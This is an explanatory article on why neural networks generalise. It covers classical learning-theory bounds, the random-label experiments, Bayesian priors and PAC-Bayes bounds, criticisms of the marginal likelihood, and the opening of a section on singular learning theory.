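# Explaining neural-network generalisation: Bayesian theory, experimental tests, and the dispute between them

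## What has to be explained, and what the two sides disagree about

In machine learning, generalisation is how well a trained model performs on new data from the same source as its training data. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs on ten thousand photographs generalises if it also classifies most new photographs correctly. Neural networks, the models behind most current artificial intelligence, often generalise well even with far more adjustable parameters than training examples, which older theory gave little reason to expect. Researchers disagree about how to explain this. Some derive what networks should do from an idealised learner that follows the rules of Bayesian probability. Others want theories that make measurable predictions about real training runs, and want to change or drop a theory when the measurements contradict it. Many researchers do some of both.

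### Fitting the data is not enough

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x when the parameters have the values θ. A training set holds n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ, and a loss function L measures how wrong an answer is. The training error is the average loss over those examples:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

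A user cares about the network's expected loss on a new example. Nobody can compute this exactly, so researchers keep some examples out of training and report the average loss on them as the test error. The difference between test error and training error is the generalisation gap. A small gap alone doesn't make a network useful, because a network that guesses at random also has almost no gap.

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random parameters θ, takes a small batch of training examples, finds the direction in which changing θ would reduce the loss on that batch fastest, and moves θ a short distance in that direction. It then repeats the step with another batch, without ever using the test data. Each step is θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the current batch.

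Low training error cannot be the whole explanation for why a trained network works on test data. Isola (2024), in *Lecture 6* of an MIT course on deep learning, gives a filing cabinet as the limiting case. The cabinet stores every training example with its answer, so its training error is zero, but it has no answer for an input outside its files.

The problem is sharper for overparameterised networks, which have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. Many different parameter settings then reach zero training error but can disagree on other inputs. For example, the line y = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and so does y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any value of c. At x = 3 these curves give 3 + 6c, which can be any number. A learner that returns c = 0 has an inductive bias, a tendency to select some functions over others that fit the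 training data equally well.

A theory of generalisation has to explain what inductive bias neural networks have, where it comes from, and why it suits the data people use. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no single learning strategy generalises on completely arbitrary data. Since neural networks do generalise on photographs and sentences, these must have some structure that the bias matches.

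### What classical learning theory offered

Until about 2016 most theorists hoped to answer with a generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on test error that holds with high probability. The simplest one takes a few lines. Suppose the labels contain no noise, and let H be the hypothesis class, the set of all functions the learner could return. A function that errs on a fraction ε of fresh examples has a chance of (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn), of getting n independent training examples all right by luck. If H contains |H| functions, the chance that any function this bad fits everything is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Set that equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits all the training data has an error of at most

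(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

With a million functions, ten thousand examples and δ = 1%, the limit is about 0.18%. The formula does not depend on how the learner picks among the functions that fit, which was a large part of its appeal.

Networks with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, so theorists replaced the plain count with subtler measures of size. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is the average, over coin-flip labels σᵢ = ±1, of the best agreement any function in the class can reach with them:

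E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If the value is near 0, the class cannot fit noise and the bound is strong, whereas a class with a value near 1 can fit anything. Uniform stability instead measures how much replacing a single training example can change the training algorithm's output, without considering the class.

By the first two measures, networks were already far too big. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the VC results were roughly tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should have been any use on new data. Yet networks with tens of millions of parameters were winning image-recognition contests. The essay still describes cautious optimism at the start of 2016 that somebody would find the sense in which real networks are simple, and that bounds would follow.

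### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, then borrowed a randomisation test from statistics. They trained standard networks once on the true data and once on a copy in which a random label replaced each true one, so a picture of a dog might carry the label "aeroplane". They kept the networks, optimiser and settings the same. Images and labels are unrelated in the copy, so a network can learn nothing from it that would help on new images.

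Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The five networks were a reduced Inception (a convolutional image classifier), the same network without batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals between layers), a reduced AlexNet (an older convolutional design), and two multilayer perceptrons (networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer). The accuracies below come from runs without data augmentation or weight decay. All five networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

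| Network | Parameters | Parameters per training image | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 33 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception, no batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 33 | 82.00% | 100.0% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 28 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 35 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
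| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 24 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. The networks had memorised fifty thousand meaningless labels almost perfectly, and training on them took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels.

The team also shuffled the pixels of every image by one fixed permutation, then by a different permutation for each image, and then replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training set. With independently shuffled pixels or pure noise, they started to converge sooner than with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie further apart than real photographs from the same class. When the team randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks learned whatever signal was left and memorised the rest, so training accuracy stayed perfect while test error climbed steadily towards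 90% as the fraction grew.

On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the full-size Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any change to its settings. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The same network scored 59.80% on the test set when trained on the true labels, also without regularisation.

These results were bad for class-wide bounds because a valid bound has to allow for the random-label run on CIFAR-10, where the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points. The true-label run has the same class of functions, the same images and the same n, so a measure that depends only on these has the same value there. A bound that permits a 90-point gap is vacuous for the true-label network, whose real gap is 14 points, because it guarantees accuracy no better than guessing. Rademacher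 complexity, for example, is close to its maximum of 1 for any class that can fit random labels. Uniform stability has the same problem, since it is a property of the algorithm that doesn't depend on the labels. Hardt and Recht, two members of the team, had recently helped to prove a stability bound for SGD.

Regularisation (any device that restrains a model from overfitting) helps networks generalise, but it can't be the main reason they do. The proposed explanation was that it keeps networks inside a small, well-behaved part of the class. Zhang and colleagues tested this by switching regularisation off. Small Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet the drop was much larger, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but the result was still hundreds of times better than chance. Inception V3 also fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels even with dropout and weight decay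 on, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels.

The paper also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network tested. It is perhaps no great surprise that suitable weights exist, but it is more surprising that SGD finds them so easily.

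A reader of *The paper that killed deep learning theory* asked what a good result for the old theory would have looked like. The author replied that the networks might have needed a hundred times as many training steps to fit random labels, or might have failed to fit them at all. Neither happened, though both were possible in 2016.

Zhang and colleagues suggested looking for an explanation in the training algorithm. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, every SGD step adds a multiple of some training input, so the final weights are a combination of training inputs. Among all the weights that fit the data exactly, only the solution with the smallest norm (the shortest weight vector) has that form. SGD therefore introduces an inductive bias that is not built into the model. But the norm predicted test error poorly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their minimum-norm solution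 had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets raised the norm to 390 and halved the error.

### From weighted bounds to Bayes

The experiment did not refute every kind of bound. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that a standard textbook of 2014, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, already covered bounds that treat the functions in a class unequally. The derivation above needs one change. Before seeing any data, give each function f a weight P(f), with all the weights adding up to at most one, and allot f the share δ·P(f) of the failure probability. A function that fits all the training data then has an error of at most

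(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

The size of the class has vanished from the formula. A class may contain functions that memorise anything, so long as the function that training returns carries a large weight. Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argues from bounds of this family that the generalisation of deep networks is neither mysterious nor peculiar to them. Isola tells students that how to measure the complexity of a deep network is still an open question. The two are closer than they sound: the formula is sound mathematics, but somebody still has to supply weights that come out large for the functions real networks learn. (Nagarajan and Kolter later found trouble for a wide family of bounds, including some that do take account of what SGD returns.)

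Weights fixed before the data arrive are what a Bayesian calls a prior. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior by the likelihood P(D | f), the probability of the training data D if f is the true function, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one:

P(f | D) = P(f) · P(D | f) / P(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior. The divisor P(D), called the marginal likelihood or Bayesian evidence, is the sum of P(f)·P(D | f) over all functions. This sum is the probability of the training data under the prior.

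If two functions fit the training data perfectly and the labels are noise-free, each has a likelihood of 1, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. With prior probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁹, those odds are a million to one in favour of the first function. If every other function misfits the data somewhere, the marginal likelihood is 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁹ and the first function has a posterior probability of about 0.999999. The weighted bound is also tighter for the first function, limiting its error to 11.5% with a hundred training examples and δ = 1%, compared with 25.3% for the second. The first function may still be false, and if the prior is badly matched to the world, the Bayesian learner is confidently wrong until enough new examples arrive.

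A natural prior for a neural network is the probability that it computes a given function when its parameters are drawn at random, as at the start of training. If a function has a prior probability of 10⁻³, then on average one random draw in a thousand produces a network that computes it. Any preference for some functions over others therefore comes from the architecture and the distribution of starting weights, before any training.

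Fifty thousand images in ten classes can be labelled in 10^50,000 ways, and the probabilities that a prior gives these labellings must add up to one. A labelling picked at random therefore has, on average, a marginal likelihood of 10^−50,000. The true labelling can have a vastly higher one if the prior favours functions like the true one. So marginal likelihood, unlike VC dimension, can differ between two data sets for the same network. Whether it differs by enough, and in the right cases, has to be measured.

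### Three things "Bayesian" can mean

People who argue about Bayesian explanations often have different claims in mind.

One is the advice that practitioners should keep a whole distribution over networks instead of a single trained one, average the predictions, and report how uncertain they are. Yarin Gal takes this approach. In the University of Oxford's *The Science of Deep Learning*, he describes Bayesian convolutional networks that improved on the best image classifiers of their day, and he also complains that machine learning has neglected falsification. Someone can accept or reject this advice without having a view on why ordinary networks generalise.

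Another claim is that training with SGD behaves like Bayesian updating. The idea is that a finished training run resembles a random draw from a posterior, though no one thinks that SGD computes one explicitly. The probability density over weights w is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nβL(w)), where φ is the prior over weights, L is here the average training loss and β is an inverse temperature. As *The Loss Kernel* (2025) notes, β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A commenter on the LessWrong essay said informally that SGD acts roughly like Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move through a space and visit each region in proportion to its probability. On this view, a network that has learned a simple pattern has most of its weights free to vary, so simple solutions fill a larger volume and SGD is more likely to end in one. The claim may be true for some networks and training recipes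 and false for others.

The remaining claim is that theorists should derive their explanations of generalisation from an idealised Bayesian learner. Singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the parameter settings that fit the data, is the most developed programme of this kind. Its classical setting is parametric Bayesian learning, according to both *The Loss Kernel* and a hostile account, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. An enthusiast's introduction, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, calls the theory, in a sense, a "non-negotiable prerequisite" for any theory of deep learning.

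The dispute is about two claims, one about training and one about explanation, and the advice to practitioners can be set aside. The claims are connected, but neither settles the other. If SGD sampled from the posterior, theorems about the posterior would apply to trained networks with little further argument. A theorist who doubts that it does can still study the Bayesian learner as an idealisation, much as physicists study frictionless surfaces, but then has to explain why the results apply to trained networks.

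### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides use mathematics and run experiments. Simon and colleagues propose learning mechanics, an experimentally tested, physics-like theory of training. They want it to proceed from first principles and expect theorists to eventually derive any assumptions made along the way. People who favour Bayesian language also don't all defend the same theory. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* describes learning in terms of free energy and heat capacity, but objects when others find such quantities by experiment and credit them to singular learning theory's particular approximation.

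The two sides differ first over where a theory's premises come from. A Bayesian theorist's main premise is the posterior, which follows by definition from the network, the prior and the data. The rest is calculation. The theory doesn't include the path that SGD takes, or the step size and batch size unless the theorist adds them explicitly. Simon and colleagues include the learning rule among the premises, together with the architecture, the data and the task, because every weight and gradient in a training run can be measured. They also welcome "top-down" theories, in which researchers measure a regularity first and look for the mathematics afterwards.

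The two sides also disagree about what result would make a theory's holders give it up. Experiments can't refute a theorem about the posterior, only the further claim that trained networks behave as the theorem describes. If that claim fails, the theorist can keep the theory by choosing another prior, using another value of β, or restricting the posterior to the neighbourhood of the trained weights. Each of these changes may be reasonable, but a sceptic worries that with enough of them the theory would fit any outcome. The natural reply is that useful idealisations are usually false in detail and that the size of the error is informative. That seems right, but it helps only if someone has measured the error or, better, predicted it.

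Demanding evidence does not commit anyone to a particular theory, either. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* holds that an approach claiming to explain large parts of deep learning should offer a clear new insight or win over sceptics with interesting experimental results. By that standard, its author credited singular learning theory with several insights and at first found learning mechanics too unambitious, but warmed slightly to one line of theory after further reading.

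Answering two questions can advance this argument. The first is whether training resembles Bayesian sampling. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an invitation to mathematicians, devotes a section to the closely related problem of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data. In small cases, researchers can test the resemblance directly by training a network many times from different random starts, counting how often each function appears, and comparing the counts with the posterior probabilities.

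The second question is whether a Bayesian account can use the architecture, the prior and the training data to predict which networks will generalise, before anyone looks at the test error. A successful account should rank networks correctly or predict their errors, and a network with a high marginal likelihood and poor test results would count against it. The two questions could have different answers. SGD might sample from the posterior almost perfectly while the posterior remains too hard to compute to give any predictions, or the marginal likelihood might predict test error well for networks whose training looks nothing like sampling.

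## The case for Bayesian theory: networks favour simple functions before training

The Bayesian case starts from the claim that, before training, networks with randomly drawn parameters compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. If this is true of the networks people use, much of the inductive bias that needs explaining comes from the architecture and the starting weights rather than from SGD.

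### How functions divide up parameter space

A model with only two parameters can favour simple functions before training. Its parameters, w and b, are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, and it answers yes on input x if wx + b is positive and no otherwise. There are eight patterns of answers on the inputs 1, 2 and 3. About 42.6% of draws give yes-yes-yes and another 42.6% give no-no-no. The two patterns that change only between 1 and 2 each occur in 5.1% of draws, the two that change only between 2 and 3 each occur in 2.3%, and the two alternating patterns never occur. A training example with the answer yes at x = 1 rules out half of the draws. Yes-yes-yes makes up 85% of the rest because it was already the most common pattern that fits the example.

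The same argument applies to real networks. Vast numbers of parameter settings compute the same function, and a function's prior probability is its share of parameter space. These shares differ enormously, and simple functions have the large ones. Functions that merely memorise the labels also fit the training data, but simple functions that fit take up far more of parameter space. If the true rule is also fairly simple, most of the parameter settings that fit the training data will predict new data well.

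In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that this bias is the main reason networks generalise. They pointed out that networks also generalise when trained with optimisers other than SGD. In earlier studies, plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at each step, came within a few per cent of SGD. Their argument still depends on training reaching functions roughly in proportion to their shares, which only a comparison of SGD with the posterior can establish.

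### From MacKay's Occam factor to Neal's infinite networks

The idea that probability theory contains a form of Occam's razor is much older than deep learning. David MacKay, who developed early Bayesian neural networks in the 1990s, illustrated it with the example of what looks like one block behind a tree. It could also be two blocks of equal height side by side. Two blocks could have produced many other views, so this particular view is less probable under the two-block hypothesis.

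For a model with a parameter w, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, write the idea as

P(D) ≈ P(D | ŵ) × (posterior width / prior width)

Here ŵ is the most probable parameter value given the data D, and the ratio of widths is the Occam factor. If the data narrow each of ten independent parameters to a tenth of its prior range, the factor is 10⁻¹⁰. A parameter that the data leave free has a ratio of 1, so having many parameters does not in itself reduce the factor. When ŵ fits the data perfectly, the right-hand side is roughly the fraction of the prior that fits the data, which is again the share of parameter space.

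This approximation covers only the area around one solution, but a network's good solutions are scattered across parameter space. Work by Radford Neal in the mid-1990s allowed researchers to treat the whole prior at once. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of contributions from its N hidden neurons. If the weights are random and independent, so are the contributions, and by the central limit theorem their suitably scaled sum approaches a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) as N grows. The outputs on several inputs likewise approach a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function whose outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process. In 2017 and 2018, several groups extended the result to deep, convolutional and residual networks.

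In this infinite-width limit, the outputs y on a set of inputs have a probability density proportional to

exp(−½ yᵀ K⁻¹ y)

The entry of the matrix K for two inputs measures how strongly the network's outputs on them vary together across random draws of the weights. Researchers can calculate it from the architecture and the variances of the starting weights, without training the network. If the label is the sign of the output and the outputs on two images are uncorrelated, each of the four possible labellings has a probability of 25%. If the correlation is 0.9, each of the two labellings that put both images in the same class has a probability of 42.8%, and each of the other two has a probability of 7.2%.

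Such a prior helps only if it correlates images of the same class. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and found that its outputs on two handwritten digits were more strongly correlated when the digits belonged to the same class. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who passed CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network with random weights. This preprocessing raised the test accuracy of a simple kernel classifier from 54% to 71%.

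The marginal likelihood of a training set is then the probability that every output has the right sign. This probability usually takes too much computation to calculate for deep networks, as *Hyperparameter Optimization through Neural Network Partitioning* (2023) notes, but good approximations exist for Gaussian processes. Valle Pérez and colleagues used expectation propagation. To check that real networks resemble the infinite limit, they took ten images of handwritten digits and sampled ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 neurons. The frequencies of the labellings agreed closely with those from the Gaussian process. This check would not work on thousands of images, because no labelling would come up twice.

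### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured the prior directly on a network small enough to sample. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network can express almost all of them. If they were equally likely, even the largest sample, ten billion random networks, would almost certainly contain no repeated functions.

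Some functions appeared repeatedly. When the team ranked them by frequency, the probability of the function with rank r was close to 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸). This formula has no adjustable constants and gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. The formula implies that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude across all possible functions, though a sample of ten billion is large enough to test only the first ten or so.

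The team measured a function's complexity with a version of Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. An algorithm reads the string and adds a word to a dictionary whenever it meets a piece that it can't copy from earlier in the string. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading forwards and backwards, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A constant string of 128 digits scores 7 by definition, and a string of the same length that needs twelve words scores 84.

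All the functions with high probability turned out to have low complexity. The probabilities broadly respected an upper limit that falls exponentially with the complexity K(f), where a and b are constants that do not depend on the function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The limit comes from algorithmic information theory, where an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short description of the network and its weight distribution is enough to rank the functions by probability and give the likely ones short codes. A function with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ needs a code of only about ten bits, so it cannot be very complex. This reasoning doesn't prove that some functions are much more likely than others, so the team had to establish that by sampling. It also doesn't rule out simple functions that hardly ever occur.

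When the team trained the small network with a variant of SGD, its test error rose with the complexity of the target function, and it generalised badly on random targets. Nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ functions are complex, so the network would fail on most conceivable tasks. The argument therefore works only if real tasks are among the simple ones. This is plausible for photographs, but the Boolean experiment can't confirm it.

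### From the prior to a limit on test error

The weighted bound of the classical theory needs the prior probability of the one function that training returns, which is hard to compute for a large network. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bounds the average error of a learner that picks its function at random. Suppose the learner picks among the functions that fit all m training examples, in proportion to their prior probabilities. The marginal likelihood P(D) is the total prior probability of those functions. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, the learner's expected error ε then satisfies

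−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(D)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The first term on the right comes from a general theorem whose penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's distribution Q and the prior P. This divergence is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over functions f drawn from Q. Here Q(f) = P(f)/P(D) for every function that fits the data, so the ratio is always 1/P(D) and the divergence is ln(1/P(D)).

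For m = 10,000 examples, P(D) = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and δ = 0.05, ln(2m/δ) is ln 400,000, or about 12.9. The right-hand side is then 1,012.9/9,999 = 0.1013, so the error is at most 1 − e^(−0.1013), or about 9.6%. The bound is this small despite the tiny marginal likelihood because it depends mainly on −ln P(D) per example, which is 0.1 here.

The bound is vacuous for random labels, as it should be, because there is nothing to learn. Counting the labellings as before, but for 10,000 images and two classes, gives an average marginal likelihood of 2^−10,000, or about e⁻⁶⁹³¹. The formula then gives an error bound of 50.1%, no better than guessing. A labelling picked at random is very unlikely to give a noticeably lower bound.

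Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the bound on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the clothing pictures of fashion-MNIST, and the images of CIFAR-10. They reduced each dataset to two classes and trained on 10,000 images each time.

| Data set | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
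| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds ranked the data sets correctly by difficulty, and they rose with the test error as the team corrupted more labels. On CIFAR-10, however, they are almost useless as guarantees. The bound of 48.5% implies a marginal likelihood of roughly e⁻⁶⁶⁰⁰, which on a logarithmic scale is not far from the value for random labels, even though the network's actual error was well below 50%.

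Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, proved a version of the bound that holds with high probability, not just on average over the learner's random choice. They tested it on 19 architectures and five image data sets. They report that it tracked how error changed with the data set, training-set size and architecture, but not how it changed with network width or the optimiser. The method misses these last two effects because it takes the width to infinity and leaves the optimiser out of the calculation.

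### Flexible models with soft preferences

A broader version of the case doesn't depend on neural networks. Wilson and Izmailov judge a model by two properties. Its support is the range of data sets to which it gives any probability, and its inductive bias is how it spreads probability among them. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity correspond roughly to support alone. A straight-line model has too little support to represent a curve, while a very large fully connected network may have wide support but spread its probability too evenly to do well on images. Wilson and Izmailov think a model should have the widest possible support, including even pure noise, but put most of its probability on structured data.

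They repeated the random-label experiment with a Gaussian process in place of the network. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the Gaussian process reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy. With the true labels, it reached 72.8% and 54.3%. So a model that isn't a neural network can memorise noise and still learn from real labels. The parallel is a little loose, because the networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted the true labels perfectly and this Gaussian process did not. The estimated marginal likelihood fell as the labels became more corrupted, both for a Gaussian process on two of the classes and for a residual network.

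Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the same point with a polynomial. He fits the coefficients wⱼ of a high-order polynomial by minimising

−ln P(y | x, w) + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

The penalty on a coefficient grows with its power of x. If the data lie on a line, the fit is close to a line, and it uses higher powers only where they are needed to fit the data. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because it penalises some functions more than others without ruling any out. A 150th-order polynomial with this penalty can fit pure noise exactly and still generalise on structured data. This ability is called benign overfitting, and many papers treat it as a mystery of deep learning.

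The polynomial example also shows that Occam's razor need not penalise large models. In Christopher Bishop's well-known 2006 textbook, the marginal likelihood selects a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson attributes this to a prior that gives every coefficient the same variance. If the prior gives higher-order coefficients smaller variances, the marginal likelihood can favour a polynomial of arbitrarily high order.

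Double descent is another supposed mystery. As a model gets more parameters, its test error often falls, then rises until the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Opper and colleagues described this in 1989, according to Wilson, and he reproduces it with a linear model. His explanation uses the effective dimensionality

Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

where the λᵢ measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions of parameter space and α is a constant. The sum roughly counts the parameters that the data pin down. It rises until the model can fit everything, and then falls as additional parameters spread the signal more thinly and leave more directions free.

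In 2020, Wilson and Izmailov predicted from their Bayesian view that error should keep falling as a network grows, given a reasonable prior and proper averaging over the posterior. They trained residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, in some runs with 20% of the labels shuffled. Single networks trained with SGD showed double descent. The double descent disappeared when they averaged the predictions of many networks sampled around several independently trained solutions. This result supports the Bayesian account of what averaging does, though most people use single networks.

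The claim that all this needs no new theory is a limited one. Older bounds show that a network generalises if training returns a function that is simple or easy to compress. Wilson cites one that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with 95% confidence. But he says it is an open question why larger networks end up with more compressible solutions, and he counts representation learning among the things that set deep networks apart. The Gaussian-process calculation of the prior leaves out representation learning because it assumes an infinitely wide network, whose kernel, Wilson and Izmailov warn, is fixed.

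### Why start from assumptions

One reason to start from a posterior is that its premises are explicit, so a failure can be traced to one of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues list four possible sources of error in their bound: SGD may not reach functions in proportion to their prior probability, finite networks may differ from Gaussian processes, expectation propagation may be inaccurate, and the inequality itself may be loose. They say the assumption about SGD most needs testing, and one of their own results counts against it. When they set the prior's variance to the value measured in SGD-trained weights, the bounds rose above 50% at every level of label corruption. They suggest that SGD may have a better bias than random sampling. The published bounds use larger variances, and with a different choice of variance for the fully connected network, MNIST came out as harder than fashion-MNIST.

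A derivation also covers cases that nobody has measured. The PAC-Bayes bound holds for any source of data, provided that the examples are drawn independently from it and the model can fit them. The result for random labels could be derived without an experiment. A pattern measured on a dozen image classifiers is not guaranteed to hold for the next one.

The third attraction of Bayesian theory is that it provides a standard for judging trained networks. If the prior is right, no method predicts better on average than averaging over the posterior, so comparing a trained network with that average shows how much predictive performance training loses. Wilson's extreme example is Solomonoff induction, an ideal learner that considers every possible program and gives exponentially more weight to shorter ones. No computer can run it, but it shows that a learner can generalise well even with an unlimited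 choice of hypotheses.

These advantages depend on fixing the premises before seeing the result. *Everything that Works Works Because it's Bayesian* (2017), a half-joking blog post by a Bayesian, describes how he and his colleagues reinterpret any successful algorithm as approximate Bayesian inference and then take credit for it. He also writes that they had dismissed overparameterised networks as bound to overfit. MacKay had not; in 1995 he wrote that Bayesians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. The joke is partly fair, and the best protection against it is to choose the prior first.

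### When the marginal likelihood picks the wrong model

Wilson and Izmailov are also among the authors of the most thorough criticism of the marginal likelihood as a guide to generalisation. Lotfi and colleagues point out that it is the probability of the training data under the prior, while a user wants to know how well the posterior predicts new data. The two can differ because the log marginal likelihood is a sum over the training examples, taken one at a time:

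ln P(D) = ln P(d₁) + ln P(d₂ | d₁) + … + ln P(dₘ | d₁, …, dₘ₋₁)

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes the log marginal likelihood as the area under a learning curve, so early predictions count as much as late ones. Suppose model A gives each of 100 examples a probability of 0.8, while model B gives the first ten a probability of 0.05 each and the other ninety 0.9 each. B predicts better by the end, but A's marginal likelihood is about 27 million times higher. At these rates, B would need around 145 more examples to catch up.

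Lotfi and colleagues produced the same effect with sums of sine and cosine waves. They generated 100 noisy points from a ninth-order sum and compared a ninth-order model with a third-order one that was too simple to represent the true function. The ninth-order model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the third-order model. The third-order model continued to have the higher marginal likelihood with up to 297 data points. A prior with smaller variances for the higher frequencies fixed the problem.

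They then estimated the marginal likelihood of 25 convolutional and residual networks. With a narrow prior on the weights, higher estimates correlated with higher test accuracy. With wider priors, the correlation turned negative, although the width of the prior had little effect on accuracy.

Tuning the prior to maximise the marginal likelihood can also cause overfitting. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) proves that when the choice of prior is unrestricted, the prior that maximises the marginal likelihood puts all its weight on the parameter settings that fit the training data best, which removes the Occam penalty.

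In reply, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites PAC-Bayes bounds, under which a high marginal likelihood guarantees low error, and calls the debate "far from concluded". Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorem but note that it requires a prior fixed in advance, so searching over a continuous range of priors forfeits the guarantee. They also note that a low marginal likelihood does not imply high error, because it gives only a loose bound and the error could be anywhere below it. If two networks have bounds of 13% and 17%, either could have the lower test error.

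Part of the objection applies only to the approximation used. The estimates for the 25 networks came from the Laplace method, which, as Lotfi and colleagues themselves stress, describes only the surroundings of one solution and penalises the number of parameters. The Gaussian-process estimate has neither fault. But the example with waves needed no such approximation, so the approximation does not account for the whole problem. The remaining problem barely weakens the explanation of the random-label experiment, where the prior stays the same and only the labels change. Comparing different networks is harder, and the theorem then needs support from experiments that vary the prior and measure the error, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) does.

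Lotfi and colleagues propose keeping only the terms of the sum for predictions made after the model has seen most of the data. In the example with waves, conditioning on 85 of the 100 points reversed the ranking, with scores of 28.9 for the ninth-order model and 11.45 for the simpler one. The new score also correlated with test accuracy across the 25 networks, whatever the width of the prior, though the largest convolutional networks were outliers. However, it is less useful for explaining generalisation, because scoring a model on examples it has not yet seen is already close to measuring how well it generalises.

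## Singular learning theory and the argument over whether it explains generalisation

The Laplace method, which Lotfi and colleagues used to estimate the marginal likelihood of 25 networks, assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around a solution. In neural networks, the loss around a solution is usually flat in some directions, and these flat directions can cross. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides a way to calculate the marginal likelihood without this assumption. The AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with a University of Melbourne mathematician who works on the theory, introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include deep networks. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether it also explains why those networks generalise.

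### Why neural networks are singular

The smallest useful example is a network with one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity, which computes f(x) = abx with two parameters, a and b. If the true function is f(x) = 0, the network fits perfectly whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. Elsewhere on the lines, only moving along the line leaves the function unchanged, but at the origin, moving along either axis does.

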